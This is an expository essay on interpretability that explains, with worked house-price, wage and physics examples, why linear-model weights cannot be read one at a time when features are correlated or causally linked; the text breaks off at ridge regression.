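# Why linear and other interconnected models resist being split into separately understandable parts

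## What does it mean to understand a model part by part?

A predictive model is a rule, usually a computer program, that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown about it. For example, a model can estimate a house's price from its floor area and number of rooms, or a patient's risk of stroke from their age and blood pressure. People who depend on these estimates often want to know how the model produces them, and researchers call the study of this question interpretability. A common approach, modular understanding, is to explain the model's parts one at a time and combine the explanations to understand the whole. This works only when someone can explain a part without also explaining the others. Large neural networks are well known for being hard to explain this way. Linear models are too, though this is less obvious, since they are the simplest predictive models in wide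 use and textbooks usually present them as easy to read.

### Features, weights and a weighted sum

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as the floor area of a house. The target is the quantity the model estimates, here the price. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

predicted price = b + w₁ × size + w₂ × rooms

The constant b, the intercept, sets the starting level. A model with a hundred features has the same form, with a hundred weights. The usual method for choosing the weights, least squares, takes houses with known prices and finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. Fitting such a model to data is called linear regression, and it goes back to the early nineteenth century. In the *Introduction* to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the statistician Christoph Molnar describes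 how classical statistics developed around linear regression, and with it the habit of reading a weight as the effect of one feature on the outcome.

A feature's raw weight depends on its units. Switching floor area from square metres to square feet shrinks its weight to less than a tenth, though every prediction stays the same. The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows how this misleads people. It fits a linear model to workers' wages from a 1985 survey, and the raw weights make union membership look like the main influence on pay. But union membership only runs from 0 to 1, while age runs over several decades. Once the weights are adjusted for each feature's spread, age, experience and education have the largest weights.

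The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean from every value and dividing the result by its standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. A standardised feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a house with a standardised size of 2 is two standard deviations larger than average. Standardising the target as well makes the intercept 0.

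Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and for two standardised variables it is the average of their product. In Molnar's chapter *Data and Models*, body mass and flipper length in 333 Antarctic penguins correlate at 0.87, so heavy penguins usually have long flippers. Correlation captures only linear dependence, and it can hide other patterns in the data. Among the same penguins, bill depth and body mass correlate at −0.47 when all three species are pooled, although heavier birds have deeper bills within each species.

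The last term is R², the share of the target's variance that a model's predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean)

An R² of 0 means the model predicts no better than guessing the average price for every house, and an R² of 1 means it makes no errors.

Now take an invented set of houses in which standardised size and standardised rooms correlate at 0.90 with each other, and at 0.80 and 0.66 with price. Least squares gives

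price = 1.084 × size − 0.316 × rooms

with an R² of 0.659. A house one standard deviation above average in both features gets 1.084 − 0.316 = 0.768, so the model puts its price about three quarters of a standard deviation above the average. Anyone can check the sum. The minus sign on rooms is odd, though, given that houses with more rooms sell for more in these data.

### Three meanings of transparency

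Whether such a model counts as interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means, and for a long time authors used the word without defining it. Lipton (2016) criticized this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and distinguished several ideas that the word had covered. One group of these ideas concerns transparency, or a person's ability to see how a model works. Lipton considered transparency at the level of the whole model, its components, and its training algorithm.

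Simulatability is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The two-feature house model easily meets this standard, but a linear model with ten thousand features does not. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees (models that sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions) are inherently interpretable, since a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a large enough linear model or tree. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that, in practice, people typically call a linear model truly interpretable only when few of its weights are nonzero.

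Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, the error surface has a known shape, and training can be proven to settle on a single best solution as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Training can be transparent in this sense even if no one knows what any particular weight means.

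Modular understanding depends on decomposability, which Lipton defined as the property that each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". A node in a decision tree might correspond to the plain description "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model to the strength of association between a feature and the target. The inputs must make sense too, so a model built on anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable. According to Lipton, linear models often need such engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data, and they then lose the decomposability that was supposed to be their advantage.

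*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study of interpretable models, later defined decomposability as the ability to analyse a model's components independently. It counts linear models as decomposable because the sign and magnitude of each weight directly indicate the feature's contribution. But independence is a much stronger requirement than an intuitive explanation, and it is far from clear that linear models meet it. Lipton had already warned that their weights are fragile. In his example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. This is probably because frail people get vaccinated more often, so in a model with no measure of frailty, the vaccination feature partly stands in for it.

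### Molnar's modular level

The argument for looking at a model's parts rests mostly on the limits of human memory. In an earlier edition of his book, in a section called *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar argued that people usually cannot grasp a whole model. Short-term memory can hold only a handful of weights, and nobody can picture the surface that a linear model with five features describes. But a single weight is easy to understand, so he proposed an intermediate level, "global model interpretability on a modular level", which concerns how parts of the model influence its predictions. The parts of a linear model are its weights, read together with the distribution of the features. For a tree, they are the splits and the predictions at the ends of the branches.

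Molnar immediately qualified this proposal. He wrote that linear models look perfect for this kind of reading, but that the interpretation of one weight is "interlocked" with all the others because it assumes that the other features stay the same. His example was also a house-price model, with a negative weight for rooms. He still thought a linear model's weights were arguably easier to interpret than a deep network's. Salih and Wang (2024), by contrast, recommend in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* that researchers treat simple and complex models alike when explaining them.

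The current third edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, dated March 2025 according to its Leanpub page, has a new chapter, *Methods Overview*, that categorizes interpretability differently. A model may be entirely interpretable, or only its parts or individual predictions may be. Molnar reserves "entirely" for the simplest models, such as very sparse linear regressions or very short trees, "if at all". He is more relaxed about parts than before, writing that a regression with hundreds of features may be too much to take in, but one can still interpret the individual coefficients. That passage omits the earlier warning about interlocked weights. The chapter instead includes a warning that several models may predict about equally well yet invite different interpretations, which leaves it unclear which model to interpret. The older wording better describes what happens inside a single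 linear model.

### Three tests of a separate part

No accepted theory decides between these readings. As late as 2026 Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga, in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), could still motivate their work by the lack of a general theory from which to design interpretable methods. But the accounts above contain three requirements that one can state precisely and check. A part of a model is separately understandable if:

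1. one can give its meaning without naming the other parts (separate meaning);
2. it stays much the same when someone refits the model, on a fresh sample or with a slightly different list of features (stability);
3. its contribution and those of the other parts add up to the whole (additivity).

Arithmetically, a linear model's prediction splits exactly into parts, because it is the intercept plus the sum of each feature value times its weight. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, gives formal reasons why linear models are clear. They have no interactions between their inputs, which he calls "a weak form of decomposability". The same change in an input also produces the same change in the output wherever you start, so knowing how the function behaves at one point tells you how it behaves everywhere.

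The same model can fail every one of the tests when it is used to explain wages or house prices, and the scikit-learn wage data show two of the failures. The fitted model puts a negative weight on age, although older workers earn more in the raw data. The tutorial explains that a weight describes what happens when one feature changes and all the others stay constant, so the meaning of the age weight depends on experience and education. In the first five records that the tutorial prints, experience equals exactly age minus years of education minus six, and the averages over all 534 workers fit that formula to within a hundredth of a year. The age weight therefore describes the difference between workers of different ages with the same education and experience, and the dataset has hardly any such workers.

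The weights are also unstable. The scikit-learn developers refitted the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the workers. In some fits, experience had a positive weight and age a negative one, while in others the signs were reversed. Two readers who each saw only one fit could confidently draw opposite conclusions about age and pay.

Additivity holds for the model's prediction, which is a sum, but it can fail for the model's accuracy. In the house data, a model with size as its only feature has an R² of 0.80² = 0.64, and a model with only rooms has 0.66² = 0.436. These add up to 1.076, or more than 100% of the variance, while the model that uses both features has an R² of 0.659. The sum is too large because the two features carry largely the same information, which gets counted twice.

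Räz would object that much of this concerns the wrong kind of understanding. He distinguishes understanding a model, meaning the function it computes, from using the model to understand something about the world. He grants that sensitivity to the choice of features is a real problem, but he assigns it to the second kind of understanding and sets it aside. The distinction is a good one, and it explains why people can disagree so flatly about linear models. As a function, the house model is completely clear, since adding one to rooms and leaving size alone lowers the output by 0.316 whatever the size is. Holding the other features fixed is no problem there, because one can type any pair of numbers into a formula. It becomes a problem for most people who look up a weight, because they want to know about houses, and houses do not gain rooms while every related quantity stays the same.

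### What ties the parts together

The weights so far have been hard to interpret separately because the features vary together in the data. Size and rooms rise and fall together, as do age and experience, so least squares has little information for splitting their joint effect into two weights. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also lists collinearity, a strong linear dependence among features, as a condition under which linear regression needs special techniques before anyone can interpret it.

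Parts can also depend on each other within the function. A garden might add a lot to the price of a house in a crowded city and almost nothing in a village surrounded by fields. Then no single number describes the effect of a garden, even if having a garden is uncorrelated with being in a city. Statisticians call this an interaction. A plain linear model has no interaction terms, which is part of its appeal and a common reason it predicts less accurately than other models.

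A subtler difficulty arises in models that compute intermediate quantities on the way from the features to the prediction. Suppose that someone rebuilds the house model in two steps. The first step computes a = size + rooms and b = size − rooms, and the second computes

price = 0.384 × a + 0.700 × b

Multiplying out the brackets shows that this model gives the same result as the original for every possible house. But both weights are now positive, so the puzzling minus sign is gone, and the parts to explain are "overall bigness" and "size beyond what the rooms would suggest". Other pairs of intermediate quantities, with other weights, would also give the same results. Surveyors measure size and rooms, which is some reason to treat those as the natural parts, but there is no such reason to favor a model's internal coordinates. In a neural network, nearly everything between input and output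 is internal, so it is an open question whether the individual units are the right parts to look at.

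## What does a single weight in a linear model say?

A weight in a linear model is the amount by which the prediction changes when one feature goes up by one unit and all the other features stay the same. In Molnar's model of daily bike rentals, which UNF Pressbooks reprints, the weight for temperature is 110.7. The model therefore predicts 110.7 more rentals for each extra degree Celsius on days that are otherwise alike. This reading follows directly from the formula, and it holds at any temperature and in any weather. (It does not carry over to interaction terms, whose weights, according to Molnar's chapter *GLM, GAM and more*, nobody can interpret in isolation.)

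Most of the difficulty comes from the condition that the other features stay the same. In the house-price example, rooms has a weight of −0.316 even though houses with more rooms sell for more. Working out the weights by hand shows why.

### Where the minus sign comes from

Least squares chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. At that point the errors are uncorrelated with every feature, because otherwise a small change in some feature's weight would reduce them further. With standardised variables, this gives one equation per feature:

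size: w₁ + 0.90 × w₂ = 0.80

rooms: 0.90 × w₁ + w₂ = 0.66

Each equation has the covariance of one feature, size or rooms, with the model's predictions on the left and that feature's correlation with price on the right. The left side has two terms because each feature is also related to the prediction through the other feature.

In matrix notation the two equations are Cw = R, where C is the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of features, and R lists each feature's correlation with price. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives w = C⁻¹R. This is the standardised version of the general least-squares formula, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) writes as (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, with X for the table of feature values and Y for the target values. With only two features, the solution is short:

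w₁ = (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.66) / (1 − 0.90²) = 0.206 / 0.19 = 1.084

w₂ = (0.66 − 0.90 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.90²) = −0.060 / 0.19 = −0.316

The numerator of w₂ explains the minus sign. Suppose the number of rooms were related to price only because large houses tend to have many rooms. Rooms would still correlate with price, at 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and w₂ would be zero. The actual correlation is only 0.66, so houses with many rooms are somewhat cheaper than their size would suggest, and the negative weight corrects for that.

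In *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar gives a plausible reason this could happen in a real market. If people like big rooms, a flat with fewer rooms may be worth more than another with the same floor area.

### The part of a feature that the others cannot predict

A different calculation gives the same weight and makes its meaning clearer. First, predict rooms from size alone. Both features are standardised, so the best linear prediction is 0.90 × size. Then subtract this prediction from the actual value:

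surplus rooms = rooms − 0.90 × size

A house has a positive surplus if it has more rooms than is usual for its size. The surplus is uncorrelated with size, and its variance is 1 − 0.90² = 0.19, so size accounts for the other 81% of the variation in rooms. If we predict price from the surplus alone, the slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of price with the surplus, −0.060, divided by the surplus's variance, 0.19. The result is −0.316, which is also the weight for rooms in the full model.

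This result is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, and it holds for any number of features. A feature's weight can be found by predicting that feature from all the others and fitting the target to the residual, the part left unpredicted. The name refers to econometric papers from 1933 and 1963, but statisticians had known the result since Yule published it in 1907, according to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020). The theorem is pure linear algebra and requires no assumptions about how the data arose.

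Some versions also remove the other features' influence from the target. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), for example, gives the weight as the covariance of the two residuals divided by the variance of the feature's residual. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that only the feature adjustment is essential. In the house data, subtracting 0.80 × size from price and fitting the result to surplus rooms gives −0.316 again, but fitting it to the original rooms feature gives only −0.060. So an analyst who fits a model with size and then checks whether rooms can explain its errors would find a weight about a fifth as large as in the joint model.

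So the weight labelled "rooms" describes surplus rooms, which can't be defined without mentioning size. In a model with ten features, each weight describes what is left of its feature after accounting for the other nine, so linear models fail the test of separate meaning.

The two weights also leave out the overall bigness that size and rooms share, which is important for prediction. A model whose only feature is the plain sum of size and rooms has an R² of 0.561, compared with 0.659 for the full model. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes the same problem in health research, where analysts often put several measures of social position into one model. If they read each weight as the effect of what is unique to its measure, they implicitly assume that what the measures share has no effect, even though the shared part may be the core of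 what "social position" means.

In a prediction, the weight multiplies the whole feature, including the part that size could have predicted. A house that is two standard deviations above average in both size and rooms has a surplus of only 2 − 0.90 × 2 = 0.2, so it has nearly the usual number of rooms for its size. The model adds 2.168 for size and subtracts 0.632 for rooms. Most of that subtraction offsets the large positive term for size rather than penalizing the house for having too many rooms.

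### What happens when a feature is left out

If each weight depends on the other features, it should change when someone removes one of them, and a simple identity gives the size of the change. *Linear Model and Extensions* calls the model with all the features the long regression and the one with fewer features the short regression. In the house example, the weight for rooms in the short regression is

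short weight = long weight + (slope of size on rooms) × (long weight of size)

0.66 = −0.316 + 0.90 × 1.084

This is the equation for rooms from the derivation above, with the terms reordered. The identity also holds for size, since 1.084 + 0.90 × (−0.316) = 0.80. When the model has no information about size, the weight for rooms includes the information about size that can be predicted from rooms, which is enough to make the weight positive.

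Economists call the difference between the two weights omitted-variable bias, but "bias" is accurate only if you want the long regression. Both weights are fine for prediction. The right number for comparing two houses is 0.66 if you know only how many rooms each has, and −0.316 if you also know that they are equally large.

Lipton's flu example, in which the weight on vaccination changes sign depending on the other features, works the same way. He gave no figures, so suppose that vaccination lowers the risk of flu by 4 percentage points among people who are equally frail, and that frailty raises it by 10 points. Suppose also that 70% of vaccinated people are frail, compared with 20% of unvaccinated people. A model with both features gives vaccination a weight of −4. A model without frailty gives it −4 + (0.70 − 0.20) × 10 = +1. Someone who looked only at the smaller model might conclude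 that the vaccine causes flu, although the model correctly describes the average difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

Lipton used a similar example in an earlier essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, on the site KDnuggets. If a model that diagnoses diabetes has blood glucose among its features, training will shift weight to that feature because it is a much better predictor than diet or exercise. The model may then lack the positive weight for sugar intake and the negative weight for exercise that one would expect. He added that such effects are even harder to sort out in models with thousands of features.

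None of this happens when the features are uncorrelated. The slope in the identity is then zero, so adding a feature leaves the existing weights unchanged, as *Linear Regression Models in Epidemiology* (2020) notes. *On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (2012) claims that the weights have a meaningful interpretation only when the features are pairwise independent. That seems too strict. Surplus rooms is a meaningful quantity that a buyer might care about, but the model's output mislabels it as "rooms".

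### Units and reference categories

Weights also depend on how the analyst encodes the features. They change with the units, for example, unless the analyst standardises the features. For a categorical feature, the analyst picks a reference category, and according to Molnar's *Interpretation*, the weight describes the change from that reference to another category. In the bike-rental model, the reference is good weather, and the weights are −379.4 for misty weather and −1901.5 for rain, snow or storms.

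If the analyst had picked misty weather as the reference instead, good weather would have a weight of +379.4 and bad weather a weight of −1522.1. With the intercept adjusted to match, every prediction would stay the same. Scikit-learn's wage model codes union membership as 1 for people who are *not* members, and the feature's weight is −0.117. Reversing the coding would give members a weight of +0.117.

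This is a smaller problem than correlation, because a reader who knows the coding can convert one set of weights into the other. But a weight for "bad weather" is incomplete without the coding.

### When "held fixed" describes almost nobody

Salih and Wang consider the standard reading of a weight unrealistic for most real data, because features are usually correlated and change together. In the house example, the standard deviation of rooms among houses of the same size is only √0.19, or about 0.44. Adding one unit of rooms at a fixed size therefore moves a house 2.3 of these standard deviations. If both features follow a normal distribution, about 16% of all houses are at least one unit above average in rooms, but only about 1% of average-sized houses are.

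Smaller steps avoid such extreme cases, since the model is linear and an increase of a tenth of a unit lowers the prediction by a tenth as much. But even a small step corresponds to an odd change, because to add rooms without adding area, an owner would have to put up walls inside the existing house.

The wage data are a more extreme case because any two of age, education and experience nearly determine the third. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so its weights describe percentage changes, not dollars per hour as the scikit-learn tutorial states. On its own, the weight of −0.031 on age means about 7% less pay per year of age. But a worker who is one year older with the same education also has one more year of experience, which has a weight of +0.035. Together, the two weights raise the predicted wage by about 1%.

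The same applies to education. Its weight of 0.055 corresponds to about 13% more pay per year of schooling if experience is held fixed. But among real workers of the same age, one more year of schooling means one year less of experience, so the same model predicts a difference of only about 5%.

Economists call the standard reading *ceteris paribus*, "other things equal". *Linear Model and Extensions* cautions against taking it too seriously, because the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem is only algebra and "we cannot hold X₁ constant using pure linear algebra". An experimenter can sometimes hold a quantity constant in the world, but the formula contains no information about how someone collected the data.

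### Predicting a price and changing it

Every reading so far has been predictive, meaning that it compares the model's estimates for different cases, such as two houses of the same size with different numbers of rooms. People often want a causal reading instead, which describes what would happen to one case if somebody intervened. An owner thinking of knocking down a wall wants to know whether her house would sell for more afterwards. She can't learn that from the weight of −0.316, which may be negative because houses with a surplus of rooms are mostly old and buyers dislike old houses.

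Lipton describes a case where mistaking an association for a cause could have been deadly. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported on a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The asthma patients in the data did die less often, but this was because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment most would have given these patients less of it.

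The scikit-learn developers raise a similar worry about the weight on education in a model of wages. Capable people may stay in school longer, so the weight may partly reflect aptitude, which the survey did not measure. This may not matter to an employer who only wants to predict how well someone will work, but it should matter to a government deciding whether to subsidise university degrees, because the subsidy might raise wages by less than the weight suggests.

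### The Table 2 fallacy

Even when a model gives a valid causal estimate for one feature, its other weights may mean something else. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, the epidemiologists Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this problem after the usual order of tables in medical papers. The first table usually describes the participants, and the second often lists adjusted estimates for every feature in a single model. Readers naturally assume that they can interpret all the estimates in the second table the same way.

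Westreich and Greenland consider a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The model also includes smoking and age. It is a logistic regression, so the weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds of a stroke, and on that scale the weights work as they do in a linear model. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. Under these assumptions, the HIV weight is a total effect, meaning that it covers every way infection changes the risk of stroke.

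If smoking makes HIV infection more likely, and HIV makes strokes more likely, then part of the harm from smoking passes through HIV. The model holds HIV status fixed, so the weight for smoking excludes that part and covers only the direct effect. Likewise, the weight for age excludes any effect age has through smoking or HIV. Interpreting the age weight causally means imagining people getting older while their smoking and HIV status stay constant, which Westreich and Greenland call infeasible and, for smokers, unethical.

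Then they add a trait that nobody measured and that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV weight is still valid, because the trait is connected to HIV only through smoking, which is in the model. The smoking weight is no longer valid, because it now includes some of the trait's effect. The age weight also becomes invalid. Suppose older people and people with the trait both tend to smoke more. Then a young person who smokes heavily is more likely to have the trait than an older person who smokes just as much. So among people who smoke equally, age and the trait are correlated, even if they are unrelated in the population, and the age weight includes part of the trait's effect.

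In the house example, what the weights mean depends on the assumed causes. If floor area influences how many rooms a builder puts in, both influence price, and there are no other common causes, then −0.316 is the total effect of rooms, but 1.084 is only the direct effect of size. The total effect of size is 0.80, because larger houses also get more rooms, which lowers the price a little. If builders instead start with a number of rooms and the floor area follows from it, then 1.084 is the total effect of size, −0.316 is the direct effect of rooms, and the total effect of rooms is 0.66. The data and the fitted model are the same in both cases, but adding rooms lowers the price in the first and raises it in the second.

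DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a set of teaching notes from a site about causal diagrams, states that usually at most one weight in a regression model can be interpreted as a total causal effect. A model must include smoking to estimate the effect of HIV but leave out HIV to estimate the total effect of smoking, so no single model can estimate both.

In *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) wrote that the practice was still common five years after Westreich and Greenland's article. Authors disagree about what to do with the other weights. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, considers them not worth reporting. Westreich and Greenland would let researchers publish direct effects if they label them as such, since another team that has no data on smoking may need its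 direct effect to check their own results. Omitting the other weights makes sense in a study of one cause, but someone who wants to understand a predictive model needs every weight to work out a prediction.

### When a causal reading is justified

A single weight is safest to interpret when its feature was randomly assigned. *Linear Model and Extensions* analyses data from LaLonde (1986), in which chance determined who entered a job training programme. The model predicts later earnings from training and ten background features, including age, education and earlier earnings. Because of the random assignment, the weight on training estimates the programme's average effect. Training should also be nearly uncorrelated with the background features, so its weight should hardly depend on which of them the analyst includes. The weights for age and education lack this justification because neither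 was randomly assigned.

Without an experiment, a causal reading depends on assumptions that the researcher has to defend. The model must include enough of the common causes of the chosen feature and the target to rule out other explanations for their association. To estimate a total effect, it must also leave out anything that the chosen feature affects. According to the primer for stroke researchers, a plain regression also assumes the same effect in every subgroup, such as young smokers and old non-smokers. In an example from *Reflection on modern methods*, the weight for starting chemotherapy can estimate how much it raises the risk of a blood clot if the causal assumptions hold.

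Researchers who want several causal effects need several models. For their stroke example, Westreich and Greenland suggest estimating the effect of HIV from a model with all three features, the effect of smoking from a model without HIV, and the effect of age from a model with age alone.

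## Why do weights swing when features are correlated?

A fitted weight depends on which cases are in the data. If two analysts each record the size, rooms and price of 100 houses in the same city, they will get somewhat different weights. Correlated features make the differences larger, sometimes so large that a weight can be positive in one sample and negative in another, as with age and experience in the scikit-learn wage data. The model's predictions usually stay about as accurate even when its individual weights change.

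### How much a weight varies between samples

The surplus-rooms calculation also shows how large these differences should be. In a sample of N houses, the least-squares weight for rooms is

weight = sum of (surplus × price) / sum of (surplus²)

Suppose each price equals a fixed weighted sum of size and rooms plus noise, an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance σ². Surplus rooms are uncorrelated with size, so size drops out of the top line, which leaves

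weight = true weight + sum of (surplus × noise) / sum of (surplus²)

The second term is the error, and its variance is σ² divided by the sum of the squared surpluses. That sum is N times the variance of the surplus. For any standardised feature f, the variance of the surplus is 1 − R²_f, where R²_f is the R² of a model that predicts f from all the other features. So

variance of the weight = (σ² / N) × 1 / (1 − R²_f)

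The first factor depends on how noisy prices are and how many houses the analyst has. The second, the variance inflation factor, equals 1 if the other features carry no linear information about f and grows without limit as they come closer to determining f exactly.

In the house data, size accounts for 81% of the variation in rooms, so the inflation factor for rooms is 1 / 0.19 = 5.26. Size has the same factor because there are only two features. An analyst needs 5.26 times as many houses to estimate either weight as precisely as she could if size and rooms were uncorrelated and prices equally noisy. With 100 houses, the typical error in the rooms weight is 0.134, compared with 0.058 without the correlation. With 40 houses it is 0.212, and about one sample in fifteen would give rooms a positive weight instead of a negative one.

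Statisticians often treat an inflation factor above 10 as a sign of severe multicollinearity. The house model is well below that, but its rooms weight is still hard to interpret, so a low factor doesn't guarantee that a weight means what its label suggests.

Textbooks usually derive the formula as above by assuming that a linear model generated the data and that the noise is unrelated to the features. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without these assumptions. A weight then varies both because the target is random even when the features are known and because the features themselves differ from sample to sample. The inflation factor measures only the first source of variance. The second disappears under the textbook assumptions and otherwise adds to the total, so the formula gives a minimum for the variance.

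### Moving one correlation

A small change to the house data shows how sensitive the weights are. Raise the correlation between rooms and price from 0.66 to 0.75 and leave the other two correlations alone. The weights become

w₁ = (0.80 − 0.90 × 0.75) / 0.19 = 0.658

w₂ = (0.75 − 0.90 × 0.80) / 0.19 = 0.158

The weight for rooms has changed from −0.316 to +0.158, and the weight for size has fallen by about two fifths, but R² has hardly changed, from 0.659 to 0.645. A reader would conclude from the first model that extra rooms make a house of a given size cheaper, and from the second that they make it more expensive.

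The numerator of w₂ is a small difference between two much larger numbers. It was 0.66 − 0.72 = −0.06 and is now 0.75 − 0.72 = +0.03, a change of 0.09. Dividing by 0.19 is the same as multiplying by the inflation factor, 5.26, so the weight shifts by 0.474.

A correlation of 0.66 estimated from 40 houses is typically off by about 0.09, so a change of this size is not unusual. It is less common for one correlation to change while the others stay the same. When rooms happen to track price closely in a sample, size usually does too, which is why the typical error in the rooms weight for 40 houses is 0.212 rather than 0.474.

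The two models make similar predictions for ordinary houses. For a house one standard deviation above average in both features, the first predicts 0.768 and the second 0.816. For a house of average size with rooms two standard deviations above average, the predictions are −0.632 and +0.316, but hardly any such houses exist, so this disagreement barely affects R². It would matter a great deal if the models were used in a city where builders divide floor space differently.

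### Directions that cost little accuracy

The two-step house model, built from the sum and difference of size and rooms, makes the cause of the swing easier to see. The sum and difference correspond to the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix C. An eigenvector is a list of coefficients, one per feature, that C only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which C does so. If the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the resulting combination. In the house data, (size + rooms)/√2 has a variance of 1.9 and (size − rooms)/√2 has a variance of 0.1. Houses vary a lot in how big they are overall and very little in how large they are for their number of rooms.

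The least-squares formula w = C⁻¹R splits up along the eigenvectors:

w = sum over k of (1/λₖ) × (uₖ · R) × uₖ

Here uₖ is the k-th eigenvector, λₖ is its eigenvalue, and uₖ · R is the covariance of that combination with the target. For the houses, this gives the weights of the two-step model:

weight on the sum: (0.80 + 0.66) / 2 / 1.9 = 0.384

weight on the difference: (0.80 − 0.66) / 2 / 0.1 = 0.700

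The size weight is the weight on the sum plus the weight on the difference, and the rooms weight is the weight on the sum minus the weight on the difference. With the correlation of 0.75, the weight on the sum is 0.408, almost the same as before, while the weight on the difference drops to 0.250. Nearly all the swing comes from the weight on the difference, because dividing by an eigenvalue of 0.1 multiplies every small change by ten.

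For predictions it is the other way round. If someone changes the weights by an amount Δw from their best values, the mean squared error rises by

sum over k of λₖ × (uₖ · Δw)²

so a change along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue costs very little. Take the original house model and raise the rooms weight by 0.3, to −0.016. If the size weight falls by 0.3 at the same time, to 0.784, R² only drops from 0.659 to 0.641. If the size weight instead rises by 0.3, to 1.384, R² falls to 0.317. Both changes are equally large as far as the weights are concerned, but the second does 19 times as much damage, which is the ratio of the two eigenvalues.

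Sharma and colleagues call the directions in which the weights can change with little effect on the fit "soft modes", after the ways a physical object can deform with little energy. The data hardly vary along a soft mode, so they only weakly constrain the least-squares weights in that direction.

Soft modes also explain why the weights of similar features so often have opposite signs. When two features are near-copies, their difference has a small variance, and a large weight on that difference raises one feature's weight and lowers the other's. With a longer series of similar features, the signs can alternate. Suppose three features measure the density around a particle over a short, a medium and a long distance. Neighbouring measurements correlate at 0.90, and the first and third at 0.81. The eigenvalues are 2.74, 0.19 and 0.07, and the eigenvector for the smallest has coefficients in the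 proportions +1, −1.93, +1. Least squares amplifies this pattern the most. For longer series of this kind, according to Sharma and colleagues, the eigenvectors look like waves whose frequency rises as the eigenvalue shrinks.

### A test on superconductors and glass

Sharma and colleagues, physicists who want to infer mechanisms from a fitted model, set two conditions for doing so. The weights should stay much the same when the model is refitted on new data from the same source. They should also make physical sense, so that similar features get weights of the same sign and comparable size. Standard accounts of multicollinearity focus on the first condition.

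They tested both on two datasets. The first contains 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The target is that temperature. Of the 81 features, one is the number of chemical elements in the material. The other 80 are ten statistics, including the mean, geometric mean and range, for each of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass and radius. The second dataset describes 40,000 particles in a computer simulation of a liquid that turns to glass. The target is how far each particle will move on average, and the 60 features are six properties of its surroundings, averaged over each of ten distances.

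For each dataset, the researchers fitted a least-squares model to each of 500 bootstrap samples, random selections from the data that can include the same case more than once. Each sample had ten cases per feature (810 superconductors or 600 particles), which they consider realistic for many applications. Across the fits, the standard deviation of a weight was often at least as large as its average. A scientist with only one such sample could easily have read the wrong sign for many features.

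The inflation factors were correspondingly high. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had a factor of around 10,000, so the other 80 features predict it with an R² of about 0.9999. That factor makes the typical error of its weight 100 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features, yet the weight was among the largest in the model. Some features in the glass data had even higher factors.

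Next, Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 cases per feature. By the variance formula, 20 times as much data should make the typical errors about 4.5 times smaller, and the fluctuations did shrink substantially. Both models were also acceptable by the usual standards, since they predicted new cases about as well as those they were fitted to. For superconductors, R² was 0.738 on the training data and 0.735 on the test data, and for glass it was 0.741 and 0.739.

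But the alternating signs remained, and the average weights were almost the same as with the smaller samples. The mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate in the same direction with the critical temperature, yet their weights had opposite signs. In the glass data, the weights for averages of the same property over neighbouring distances alternated in sign.

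More data could not have fixed this. The inflation factor describes how far a fitted weight differs from the value it would have with unlimited data. It does not measure whether that value is easy to interpret. The weight of −0.316 for rooms follows exactly from the three correlations and contains no sampling error, so adding a million houses with the same correlations would not change it.

Opposite signs on similar features may have a physical explanation, although Sharma and colleagues regard them as physically inconsistent. The mean of a set of unequal positive numbers is always larger than their geometric mean, and the gap tends to grow as the numbers spread out. Opposite weights on the mean and geometric mean of atomic mass could therefore reflect a real dependence on how much the atoms in a material differ in mass. As with surplus rooms, the pair of weights would then have a clear meaning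 even though neither weight has one by itself. With dozens of overlapping features, though, we can rarely name what each combination measures.

### Ridge regression

A common remedy is to penalize large weights. Ridge regression minimizes the usual squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, with a number α that sets the strength of the penalty. For standardised variables, the solution is

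w = (C + αI)⁻¹R

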